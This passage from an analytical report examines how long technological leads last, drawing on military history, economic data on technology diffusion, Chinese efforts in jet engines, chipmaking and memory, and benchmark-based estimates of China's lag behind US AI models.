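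### Why there is no average lead

The average of Brow's three figures is between seven and eight years, but it is weak evidence that the next lead will last that long. Brow picked his cases because they were important or surprising, although he calls them representative of technological innovation as a whole. He also says that stealth interested him mainly for how long its advantage lasted. Choosing cases this way favours long leads and tends to leave out short ones, such as an improved gunsight that an enemy could match in three months.

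Lists like this also have the opposite fault of making leads look shorter than they are, because they include only leads that ended and so leave out states that never tried to catch up. The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years over the Soviet Union and 19 over China, but it has lasted more than 80 years over most countries. Wartime Germany had first-rate physicists and looked into building a bomb, then decided to spend its resources elsewhere. For a leader with one determined rival, though, the four-year lead over the Soviet Union is more relevant than the 80-year lead over most countries.

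Three cases are also too few to show which of four variables matters most, and the same evidence could support a quite different ranking from Brow's. He puts integration and an unstable political situation first, and says that secrecy can prolong a lead only slightly. That fits radar, where Germany caught up by reorganizing, but it fits stealth less well, because secrecy helped keep the Soviet Union from even trying to catch up.

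### Money and organization

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz 2010) argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much the armed forces have to change to use it. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory.

The money needed to adopt an innovation depends on what each unit costs and on whether the underlying technology is sold commercially or exists only for military use. The organizational change is greater if a force has to rethink its main job, recruit and train different people, or take status away from powerful groups such as fighter pilots. An innovation that is cheap and easy to fit in should spread fast. If it is expensive, only rich states will adopt it, and the rest have to try to counter it, find an ally who has it, or stay neutral. Horowitz had already set out these options in a dissertation of the same title.

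The leading force can find it hardest to adopt an innovation that requires deep changes. Horowitz's later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British had the best battleships in the world and saw the carrier as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and changed naval warfare. This resembles the leapfrogging that Brezis and colleagues described in trade.

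The theory explains some features of Brow's cases. The American wartime project to build nuclear weapons cost about $20 billion at 1996 prices, but a state can keep such weapons outside its normal forces and change little else. So a few states with the money and the will should get them fairly soon, and most should never get them. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship, but organization was the difficult part. Stealth is expensive and almost purely military, and according to Horowitz's article, technology from military research is generally harder to imitate.

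However, the theory fits the evidence only loosely and does not predict how many years a lead will last. Germany reorganized its air defenses within months once bombers were overhead, which suggests that a threat can quickly overcome organizational resistance. The theory's emphasis on money also does not easily explain China's thermonuclear bomb or the atomic bomb built by North Korea, one of the poorest countries to have built one. Part of the explanation is that the science is now widely known and newcomers can avoid the first builders' mistakes, so building a bomb becomes cheaper over time.

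Organizational capacity is harder to measure than money. When Horowitz applied the theory to the spread of suicide bombing among terrorist groups, he used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. In an exchange published by H-Diplo | ISSF, critics replied that age was the wrong measure and size would be better. Without an agreed measure, researchers can attribute any failure to low organizational capacity after the fact, as they can with Abramovitz's social capability.

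## How long civilian technologies took to reach other countries and firms

Three weapons are too few to show whether leads were getting shorter. Civilian technologies offer far more cases, because technologies such as railways, telephones and computers reached different countries at different dates. By the late twentieth century, well before AI could have helped, new inventions reached other countries and attracted competing firms much sooner than they had in the nineteenth. Followers made much less progress in matching how widely the leaders used these inventions.

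### How long inventions took to arrive

Adoption lags are hard to measure because governments rarely recorded the first use of a technology. Comin and Hobijn (2003), in *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, point out that Bell invented the telephone in 1876 but most countries published no figures on their networks until 1900. Officials tend to start counting a technology once it has become important, long after it arrived.

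Economists therefore infer when a technology arrived from how its use later grew. Comin and Mestieri (2017) did this in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* for the 25 technologies mentioned earlier, from the mule spindle (1779) to the internet (1983). They measured use by quantities such as tons of steel from electric furnaces or the number of computers. Use usually grows fast just after a technology arrives and more slowly later, and the curve has roughly the same shape in every country. Economists can therefore estimate how long a country has had a technology from how far growth in its use has slowed.

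In simplified form, the curve is

ln(use) = level + trend × t + b ln(t − τ − D),

where t is the year, τ (tau) is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The expression t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived, and the last term adds b/(t − τ − D) to the yearly growth in use. If b is 1, a technology that arrived ten years ago gets an extra 10 percent of growth a year, and one that arrived 50 years ago gets an extra 2 percent. Suppose an economist finds that in 1950 a country's use of a technology invented in 1880 had an extra 5 percent of growth. The technology must have arrived 20 years earlier, in 1930, so the lag was 50 years. The full equation also allows for national income, because richer countries buy more of most things.

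The method fails if a country's records begin after growth has settled down. Comin and Mestieri dropped about a third of their 1,841 country-technology pairs because the estimate was too imprecise or put a country's adoption well before the invention. The average lag in the rest was 42 years. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) had found an average of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri's estimates show that these averages mix very long lags for old technologies with short ones for new technologies.

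| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Range for the middle 80 percent of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 21 to 180 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 years | 26 to 120 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 4 to 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 16 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 6 to 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 11 to 17 |
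| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 3 to 9 |

The lag is about 1 percent shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves about every 65 years. The newest technologies exaggerate this trend because the average leaves out countries that a technology has not reached, and nothing invented in 1983 can have a lag of 50 years yet. The internet figure covers only 42 countries. But this problem can't explain the drop from 73 years for railways to 36 for cars, since both were more than a century old by 2000.

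Newer technologies don't always spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extends the estimates to more recent inventions and finds average lags of seven years for third-generation mobile networks and two years for fourth-generation ones, but 56 years for solar power, which dates from 1954. Solar power probably spread slowly mainly because it was very expensive for decades. Taken separately, differences between technologies explain 58 percent of the variation in these lags and differences between countries explain 28 percent, so a trend across all technologies is a poor guide to any single one.

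Adoption lags are also longer than leads because they are measured from the invention, and even the leading countries were slow to adopt. Comin and Hobijn calculate that steamships began adding more than sailing ships to the growth of the American merchant fleet only in about 1875, over 85 years after the first steamship. The gap in years between two countries' adoption curves is closer to a lead. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013), an earlier version of the same study, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer put Indonesia 131 years behind Britain in steam and motor ships, and Vietnam 11 years behind the United States in computers.

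Even that distance measures the use of a technology, not the ability to make it, since Vietnamese offices could buy computers without anyone in Vietnam knowing how to design a processor. The fall in adoption lags is good evidence that buyers abroad got new technology sooner, but only weak evidence that rivals learned to build it sooner.

### Why followers got faster

Comin and Hobijn measured how quickly 23 leading industrial economies converged in their use of technologies. The rate rose from 10 percent a year before 1945 to 13.7 percent afterwards, which shortened the time needed to halve a difference from about seven years to about five. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, used data on many more countries and found a slower average rate of 4 percent a year. It also found that convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed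 since 1925 as for earlier ones.

Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies faster when they had better-educated people, were more open to trade and already used the previous technology. They suggest that convergence sped up after the war because the industrial countries became more alike in these respects. This is a conjecture, and their sample, like Abramovitz's, is flawed because it includes only countries that became rich. If they are right, some of the acceleration could happen only once, because a follower that is already as well educated and open as the leader can't speed up much more in this way.

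Followers that bought new equipment didn't always choose the most modern kind. West German steel output was 86 percent lower in 1946 than in 1938, compared with 36 percent in the rest of Europe, so Germany had to rebuild much more of its industry and had a good opportunity to install the latest furnaces. Yet over the next 15 years it relied more than its neighbors on the old Bessemer process. Its merchant fleet grew almost sixteenfold between 1949 and 1960 but didn't become more modern than the Scandinavian fleets. Abramovitz's argument that a backward country gains more from each replacement depends on the country replacing old machines with the best available, which these German industries often didn't do.

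### Years behind the United States

In *World Technology Usage Lags* (2006), Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured something closer to the calendar lag. For each country and technology, they looked for the year in which the United States last had the same use per person. Uruguay, for example, produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years.

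Such lags can be very long even where a technology is familiar. In 1990, 70 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Henry Ford sold his first Model T. Most of these countries had already had some cars for decades.

The average usage lag is much shorter for recent technologies, but Comin and colleagues warn that this may only reflect their age. No country can lag the United States by more years than the technology has existed. One way to adjust for this is to divide each average lag by the technology's age when the lag was measured, as in the last column below.

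| Technology | Year measured | Age of technology | Average usage lag | Lag as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1970 | 94 years | 63 years | 67% |
| Cars | 1990 | 105 years | 66 years | 63% |
| Electricity | 1990 | 108 years | 58 years | 54% |
| Air passengers | 1990 | 87 years | 34 years | 39% |
| Personal computers | 2002 | 29 years | 18 years | 62% |
| Internet | 2002 | 19 years | 9 years | 47% |
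| Cell phones | 2002 | 29 years | 8 years | 28% |

Countries were on average 66 years behind the United States in cars and 18 years behind in personal computers, but the two lags are almost the same relative to the age of each technology. By this rough measure, followers were no quicker to use computers widely than they had been to use cars. Cell phones spread faster, though their lag is short partly because the United States was not the leader, with 32 countries having more cell phones per person in 2002.

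Comin and colleagues measured the lag at several dates only for electricity. On average, countries were 46 years behind the United States in 1950, 52 in 1970 and 58 in 1990. The average country's use rose over those 40 years from the American level of 1904 to that of 1932, but the country fell 12 years further behind. The later samples include more countries, which may explain part of the increase in the lag.

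Some countries caught up very fast. Comin and colleagues also calculated how many years countries lagged the United States in income per person. South Korea's lag fell from 183 years in 1950 to 34 in 2000, so its income per person grew as much in 50 years as that of the United States had in about two centuries. Argentina's lag grew from 16 years to 59. The number of years a country lags therefore doesn't reliably predict how long it will take to catch up.

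### Faster arrival, wider gaps in use

Comin and Mestieri compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world. They found that the gap in when technologies arrived narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they were used widened. Their fitted trends give an average lag between invention and arrival of 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere for a technology invented in 1820. For one invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years. The difference thus shrank from 42 years to a little over three.

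Western countries have used new technologies more intensively than the rest of the world, and the gap is wider for more recent inventions. Comin and Mestieri adjust for each country's income and for when the technology arrived, so a country doesn't score low merely because it is poor or started late. On their fitted trend, the rest of the world eventually used a technology invented in 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, but one invented in 1983 only 24 percent as intensively. They note that the pattern might instead be a single drop around 1860, though a steady decline fits the data better.

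Incomes diverged along with technology use. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew by a factor of about 3.9. When Comin and Mestieri put their trends in arrival and use into a model of economic growth, the ratio grew by a factor of 2.95. That is about 75 percent of 3.9, so they attribute 75 percent of the divergence to technology. In the 2013 version, the share was 80 percent, or 67 percent under a different assumption about how demand for technology rises with income.

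In the model, late arrival accounts for about half of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, when Western countries got the new industrial technologies decades before other countries. Differences in how intensively countries used the technologies account for the divergence in the twentieth century. If the rest of the world had kept its early intensity of use, the income ratio between Western countries and the rest would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

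These results don't establish what caused the divergence, and Comin and Mestieri say they are not trying to explain why use diverged. Bad government, for instance, could keep a country poor partly by discouraging firms from buying machines and partly in other ways, in which case supplying more machines might not help much.

More recent data suggest that the gap in use may have started to close, but they are not really comparable with the older series. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* finds that developing economies use 4G mobile networks 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones. The underlying figures count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, while the older series for telephones and computers count actual equipment.

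### How soon rival firms followed

A country can adopt a technology by importing it, but a firm that enters a competitor's market must offer its own product. Evidence about firms is therefore more relevant to how long a leader goes without competitors.

The American economist Mansfield collected data from 100 US firms for a 1985 paper on how fast industrial secrets leak. Within about 12 to 18 months, rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process. Within about a year, they had detailed information on how a new product or process worked.

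A firm's lead lasts longer when news of its work leaks more slowly or when rivals take longer to imitate it. Suppose a firm launches a product three years after deciding to develop it, and a rival hears of the decision after 15 months. If the rival also needs three years, it launches 15 months after the leader. If it can learn from the leader's work and finish in two years, it launches only three months after. But if it waits until the product has been on sale for a year and then takes two years, the leader has the market to itself for three years.

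A firm that knows how a product works may avoid some failed experiments, but it still has to pay for design work, testing, equipment and training to copy it. In a survey of research on innovation, Mansfield treated the cost of imitation, and how much patents add to it, as questions separate from the speed of diffusion. The Soviet Union took almost four more years to build its atomic bomb after spies had delivered the design, an extreme example of why these questions are separate.

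New products faced competitors much sooner as the twentieth century went on. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations in the United States and measured the time from each product's commercial introduction to when competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations of 1967 to 1986, halving roughly every 25 years.

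This is the strongest evidence that followers were speeding up before AI, but easier copying may not explain all of the speedup. A product that hardly anyone buys for 20 years attracts few competitors, even if it is easy to copy. If customers began buying later products sooner, competitors would have had a reason to enter sooner. Patents alone are unlikely to explain the early figure of 33 years, which is much longer than a single patent lasts.

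Entering a market is also much easier than matching the leader. The first competitor may sell a cheap, inferior version while the original firm stays well ahead in quality for years. Agarwal and Gort's interval measures how long the follower took to reach the leader's starting point, and by then the leader had usually improved its product. The interval therefore resembles a calendar lag for the first version of the product, and does not measure the capability gap or the catch-up time.

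Competitors took an average of 3.4 years to enter the market for products introduced from 1967 to 1986, so AI that let them copy those products instantly would have saved them only that long. At the start of the century, the same technology could have saved a competitor 30 years. AI can therefore save competitors a lot of time only where they still take a long time to enter.

### Spreading a technology or inventing it

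The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that people who study the rise and fall of great powers have paid too much attention to who invents things. He argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy fastest. Such technologies, like electricity, have uses in very many industries.

Ding argues against the "leading sector" account, in which a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. The country invents the key products, earns large profits while it has little competition, and pulls ahead of its rivals. According to this account, the leading sectors were textiles and steam engines in the First Industrial Revolution, and electricity and chemicals in the Second. A country loses its economic lead, on this view, when another takes over the newest industries.

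The two accounts point to different countries in the Second Industrial Revolution, in the decades before the First World War. Germany had the best chemical industry and was very strong in electrical equipment, so the leading-sector account suggests that it should have been Britain's main successor. The United States became the leading economy instead. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used them to make firearms, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. This required a great many competent mechanical engineers but not the best scientists, and American technical schools and colleges trained those engineers.

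Comin and Mestieri's results fit Ding's argument in one respect, because they find that how widely countries used technology mattered more to incomes in the twentieth century than when they first got it. But they compare rich countries with the rest, whereas Ding compares great powers that were all fairly advanced. Wide use could also be partly a result of economic success, since firms in a growing economy have more money for machines and more customers to serve.

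The effects of inventing a technology and spreading it are hard to separate when the same country does both. Comin and Hobijn list ten major innovations of the twentieth century and place eight of them in the United States. They also find that rich countries generally adopt new technologies first, wherever the inventors live. Abramovitz stressed another explanation for America's rise, its size and natural resources. Ding can show that invention was not enough for Germany, but with only three industrial revolutions to compare, he can't establish how much of the American lead came from diffusion.

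The argument also applies better to a productivity lead across a whole economy than to a lead in a single weapon such as the atomic bomb. A productivity lead requires thousands of firms to change how they work, so a rival that copies the invention may still be decades behind in using it. Building a bomb doesn't require such widespread change, so the Soviet Union could do it while most of its economy remained far less productive than America's.

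## Why complex hardware stays hard to copy

Rival firms entered new markets sooner and sooner during the twentieth century, but advanced weapons may have become harder to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. Germany copied a British battleship in three to five years, while China worked for more than 20 years on a stealth fighter that Gilli and Gilli still judged inferior to the American one.

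In 1906 the British navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ships. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships. The head of its navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, worried about the cost of bigger ships and obstructed German research on turbines. But by 1911 German companies were building turbines as good as Britain's, and six inches of their armor plate protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

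China had a lot of help with its stealth fighter, the J-20. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters. China also had Russian instructors, Western business partners and the wreck of the F-117 that Serbian forces shot down in 1999. Yet the J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and without the engines its designers wanted. It took about 20 years to develop, as the F-22 had. It was somewhat cheaper, costing an estimated $100 million to $120 million per aircraft, compared with $143 million for the F-22.

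### What a stolen design leaves out

Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to copy because they have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any component may interfere with another. Three hundred components can form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 can form about 45 billion. In most pairs the components never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do, often by building the aircraft and testing it.

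Much of what engineers learn by building complex hardware is tacit knowledge that isn't in the blueprints. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it visible to radar. Even the United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a material it had produced for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. It had kept few records and lost almost all the staff who knew the process, and making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

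Individual spies and defectors also have less to offer than they once did. Klaus Fuchs could describe the essentials of an atomic bomb to Moscow, but each of the more than 6,000 engineers who worked on the F-35 fighter knew only a small part of it. Gilli and Gilli thought that computer-aided design and AI could support engineers' judgment but not replace it, though they wrote before today's AI models existed.

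A follower may also understand a design but lack the tools to make it. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal precisely enough. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of Western export controls. A follower that can buy what it lacks may not need decades of experience. This supports an objection by the political scientist Robert Farley in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). Farley accepts the argument for the most advanced weapons but points out that it leaves out the arms trade, and that export controls and patent law also slow copying.

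Another weakness of the comparison between Germany and China is that the two followers were very different. Germany already had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies in 1906, while China in the 1990s was still building fighters to Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference in speed must therefore come from absorptive capacity. Japan is a better test because it was a leader in high technology in the 1980s and had worked with American weapons makers for decades. Its F-2 fighter, developed from the American F-16, was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. That suggests complexity matters even for a very capable follower.

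### Chinese fighters and their engines

China's fighters have improved greatly since 2019. By most outside estimates, China has built more J-20s than the 195 F-22s that the United States built. It showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in November 2024 and test-flew two new tailless aircraft the next month. None of these aircraft has fought a comparable opponent, so it is uncertain how far they trail American ones, and the 2019 assessment may no longer hold.

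The engine has been the hardest part of a jet aircraft to copy. Burning fuel drives a turbine whose blades sit in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. The blades survive because they are made of special alloys and cooled by air flowing through tiny channels inside them. Elsewhere, an error of a tenth of a millimeter can matter. An engineer can measure the blades of a foreign engine but can't easily tell how the manufacturer cast the metal or how many castings it threw away.

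China has been trying to build advanced jet engines for about 50 years. In 1975 it bought a license for the British Rolls-Royce Spey engine, but it could not build the whole engine from Chinese parts until the early 2000s. In the 1980s it began work on a more modern engine, the WS-10, and it later had Russian Su-27 fighters and their engines to study. Gilli and Gilli cite a report that at one point Chinese engines needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, while the Su-27's engines needed one every 400. For a fighter that flies 15 hours a month, that means an overhaul every two months instead of about every two years.

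Reliability matters more for engines than for most machines. Gilli and Gilli note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter (*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, The Diplomat, 2019). China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. In 2015 the engine intended for the J-20 fighter exploded in a ground test, and three years later its engineers reportedly still had not found the underlying cause. At China's main air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s flew with Russian engines.

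China has made real but slow progress since then. J-20s performed at the same show in 2021 with Chinese engines, and new Chinese fighters now mostly use them. In 2023 a J-20 flew with two WS-15s, the engine its designers had wanted from the start. The first F-22 had flown with its intended engines 26 years earlier, in 1997. China's C919 airliner, in service since 2023, relies on engines from CFM, an American-French company. When the US government suspended exports of these engines for several weeks in 2025, there was no certified Chinese engine to replace them.

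### Lithography, processors and memory

Chipmakers use lithography to print circuits on silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. A laser produces this light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors.

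Japanese researchers printed patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. The Dutch company ASML, now the only seller of EUV machines, shipped its first research models in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in mass production around 2019. Even with the leader's machines, it took more than 30 years to get from those early experiments to mass production.

China can't buy ASML's EUV lithography machines because the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block their sale. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* reports that former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from ASML machines, and that one source said the prototype would have been impossible without the engineers. The government wants the prototype to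 produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still made no chips by August 2026. In the fall, a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source's performance is far below commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, the South Korean engineer Ahn Jin-ho, said China had announced a DUV machine years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

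China is closer to making its own immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that production has started, with limited commercial use to follow. But James puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports that in September 2026 an analyst at the bank UBS compared China's ability to build lithography tools with ASML's in 2004, which implies a lag of 22 years.

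Chinese processors lag much less, mainly because Chinese factories still use machines they bought from ASML. In 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China was a decade behind the United States in chip technology (Fortune, 2024). Newer measurements suggest a shorter lag. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examined the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, and found that SMIC had matched the density of the Taiwanese company TSMC's N6 process without EUV. SMIC did this by printing a fine pattern in several passes with DUV light.

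SMIC fits 113.4 million transistors on a square millimeter and TSMC's N6 process fits 107.7 million, according to James's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026). TSMC began mass production with N6 in 2020 and Huawei launched the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, so SMIC trails by about five years in density. James puts the finished processor level with those in leading Android phones of three years earlier. But density doesn't measure cost, and extra passes take time and make defects more likely. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* finds SMIC's process well short of TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5-nanometer processes, the first of which also date from 2020.

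High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to AI processors, and a shortage of it limits how many of these processors China can make. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Chinese company CXMT planned to start producing a version called HBM3E by the end of 2026. The Korean company SK Hynix started in March 2024, almost three years earlier. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, although Huawei was shipping some without naming the source.

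| Technology | Chinese milestone | Leader's comparable milestone | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools overall | Level in September 2026 | ASML's level in 2004 | 22 years |
| EUV machine | Prototype reported in 2025 | First research machines shipped in 2006 | 19 years or more |
| Processor density | SMIC's N+3 process, late 2025 | TSMC's N6, 2020 | 5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | HBM3E production planned by end of 2026 | SK Hynix, March 2024 | Almost 3 years |

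The milestones used to measure these lags don't match perfectly. For example, ASML's research machines went to outside laboratories, while China's prototype is still in the laboratory where it was built.

### Why catching up takes years

Hardware engineers often wait a long time to learn whether a change worked. A wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced chip factory. If a follower has to solve 20 problems, and each shows up only after engineers have fixed the one before, the work takes five years at three months a try, even if every fix works the first time. A programmer who can test a change in a day would finish in less than a month. A follower can pay for many experiments at once, but this helps less when one result determines what to try next. Similarly, if a jet engine blade cracks only after 500 hours of use, engineers have to run it that long to discover the problem.

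Small differences in skill also multiply over many steps. Suppose a memory stack has 12 layers and works only if every layer does. If each layer has a 97 percent chance of working, about 69 percent of the stacks work. At 89 percent, only 25 percent do, so a follower that is 8 percentage points worse at each layer ends up with about a third as many good stacks. At the yields reported for CXMT and SK Hynix, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each one that works. CXMT then has fewer working chips to sell and fewer customers to report faults.

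Specialized suppliers need time to learn too. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its mirrors, which Zeiss improved over decades of work with ASML. A new Chinese mirror maker needs a lithography company to test its mirrors, and that company needs good mirrors before it can sell a machine. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking lithography systems are Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). This is progress towards independence, but the share doesn't show how finely the machines can print, and the remaining components may be the hardest to replace.

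The leader keeps improving while followers catch up. When SMIC reached the density of TSMC's 2020 process in late 2025, TSMC was starting mass production of its 2-nanometer chips, several steps ahead. SMIC's process was also 38 percent less dense than 18A, the newest process from the American company Intel.

### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

China caught up much faster in clean-energy manufacturing. The Chinese company Suntech opened its first solar-cell production line in 2002, and by 2008 China made more solar cells than any other country. By 2021 it had at least about 80 percent of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. Sony of Japan sold the first commercial lithium-ion cells in 1991, but by 2017 the largest maker of batteries for electric cars was CATL, a Chinese company founded in 2011. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD sold more fully electric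 cars than the American company Tesla.

These followers could buy much of what they lacked. Chinese solar companies bought production equipment from Germany, the United States and elsewhere, and the sellers often helped set it up. A factory makes huge numbers of nearly identical cells, so engineers can try a change and see the result quickly. A slightly inefficient solar panel still sells at a lower price, whereas an airline won't buy a slightly unreliable engine. Large subsidies and a large home market paid for the learning. CATL's founders had also already spent more than a decade making batteries for phones and other devices.

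Electric cars let China avoid one of the hardest parts of catching up, which was matching the gasoline engines and gearboxes that foreign carmakers had spent a century improving. An electric car needs neither a gasoline engine nor a complex gearbox, so much of the foreign carmakers' experience lost its value, as in the leapfrogging that Brezis and colleagues described. Chinese companies could concentrate on batteries, where they were already strong.

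## How far followers trail the leaders in AI

China is years behind in jet engines and chipmaking tools, but only months behind in AI models. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and a few put them almost level. People who disagree about the lag mostly agree on which models are better, but differ over which tests to use and how to convert the scores into months.

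### From test scores to months

Epoch AI measures China's lag behind the United States using the ECI, its combined benchmark score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. With data up to December 2025, these daily lags ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged the seven months mentioned earlier.

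The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. Although the lag was long, the gap in scores was fairly small, because American developers improved on GPT-4 only slightly in the following year. In May 2024 their best model was three or four points ahead of the best Chinese one, according to scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

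Those newer scores also show how abruptly the lag can change. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points. That was about level with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the previous November, so China was almost eight months behind. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 and slightly beat GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from February. That cut the lag to 5.3 months. No Chinese developer had released anything better by the end of August, so the lag had grown to almost seven months. The lag is therefore shortest when measured on the day of a big Chinese release.

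### Why eight points can mean four months or six

Epoch AI makes a similar comparison between open-weight and closed models. The averages given earlier, four months and 8 points, cover January to May 2026. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was three months.

At the frontier's pace of about 15 points a year, the leader would need longer than four months to gain 8 points:

8/15 × 12 = 6.4 months.

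Both inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI puts the pace at 13 to 18 points a year, and the average gap could be anywhere from 7 to 11 points. But even the smallest gap divided by the fastest pace gives a lag of 4.7 months.

The sudden jumps in the frontier explain part of this difference, but Epoch AI's rule for deciding when a model has caught up explains more. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, it counts as having caught up. An open model that scores 151 is probably worse than a closed one that scores 153, but if it comes out ahead in one recalculation out of ten, Epoch AI treats the two as equal and measures the lag from a later date. When Epoch AI requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rises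 from four months to six, close to the 6.4 from simple division.

This lenient rule also helps explain why open-weight models seem closer to the frontier than Chinese models do, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The comparison between countries allows a difference of only one point. Another reason is that some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024 were American, such as Meta's Llama models.

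Even with a strict matching rule, dividing the point gap by the leader's yearly gain can give a different lag from comparing release dates, because division assumes that the leader improves at a steady pace. On April 22, 2026, the best Chinese model was 7.6 points behind, or six months at 15 points a year. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points, or 8.6 months. Measured by release dates, the lag grew by one day. A new leading model can therefore sharply change the lag calculated by division, but it doesn't affect the lag measured by release dates until the follower matches it.

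### Different tests, different lags

Estimates of how far the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks its developer chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it in April 2026 and found it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

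CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results into one score per model, much as the ECI does. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

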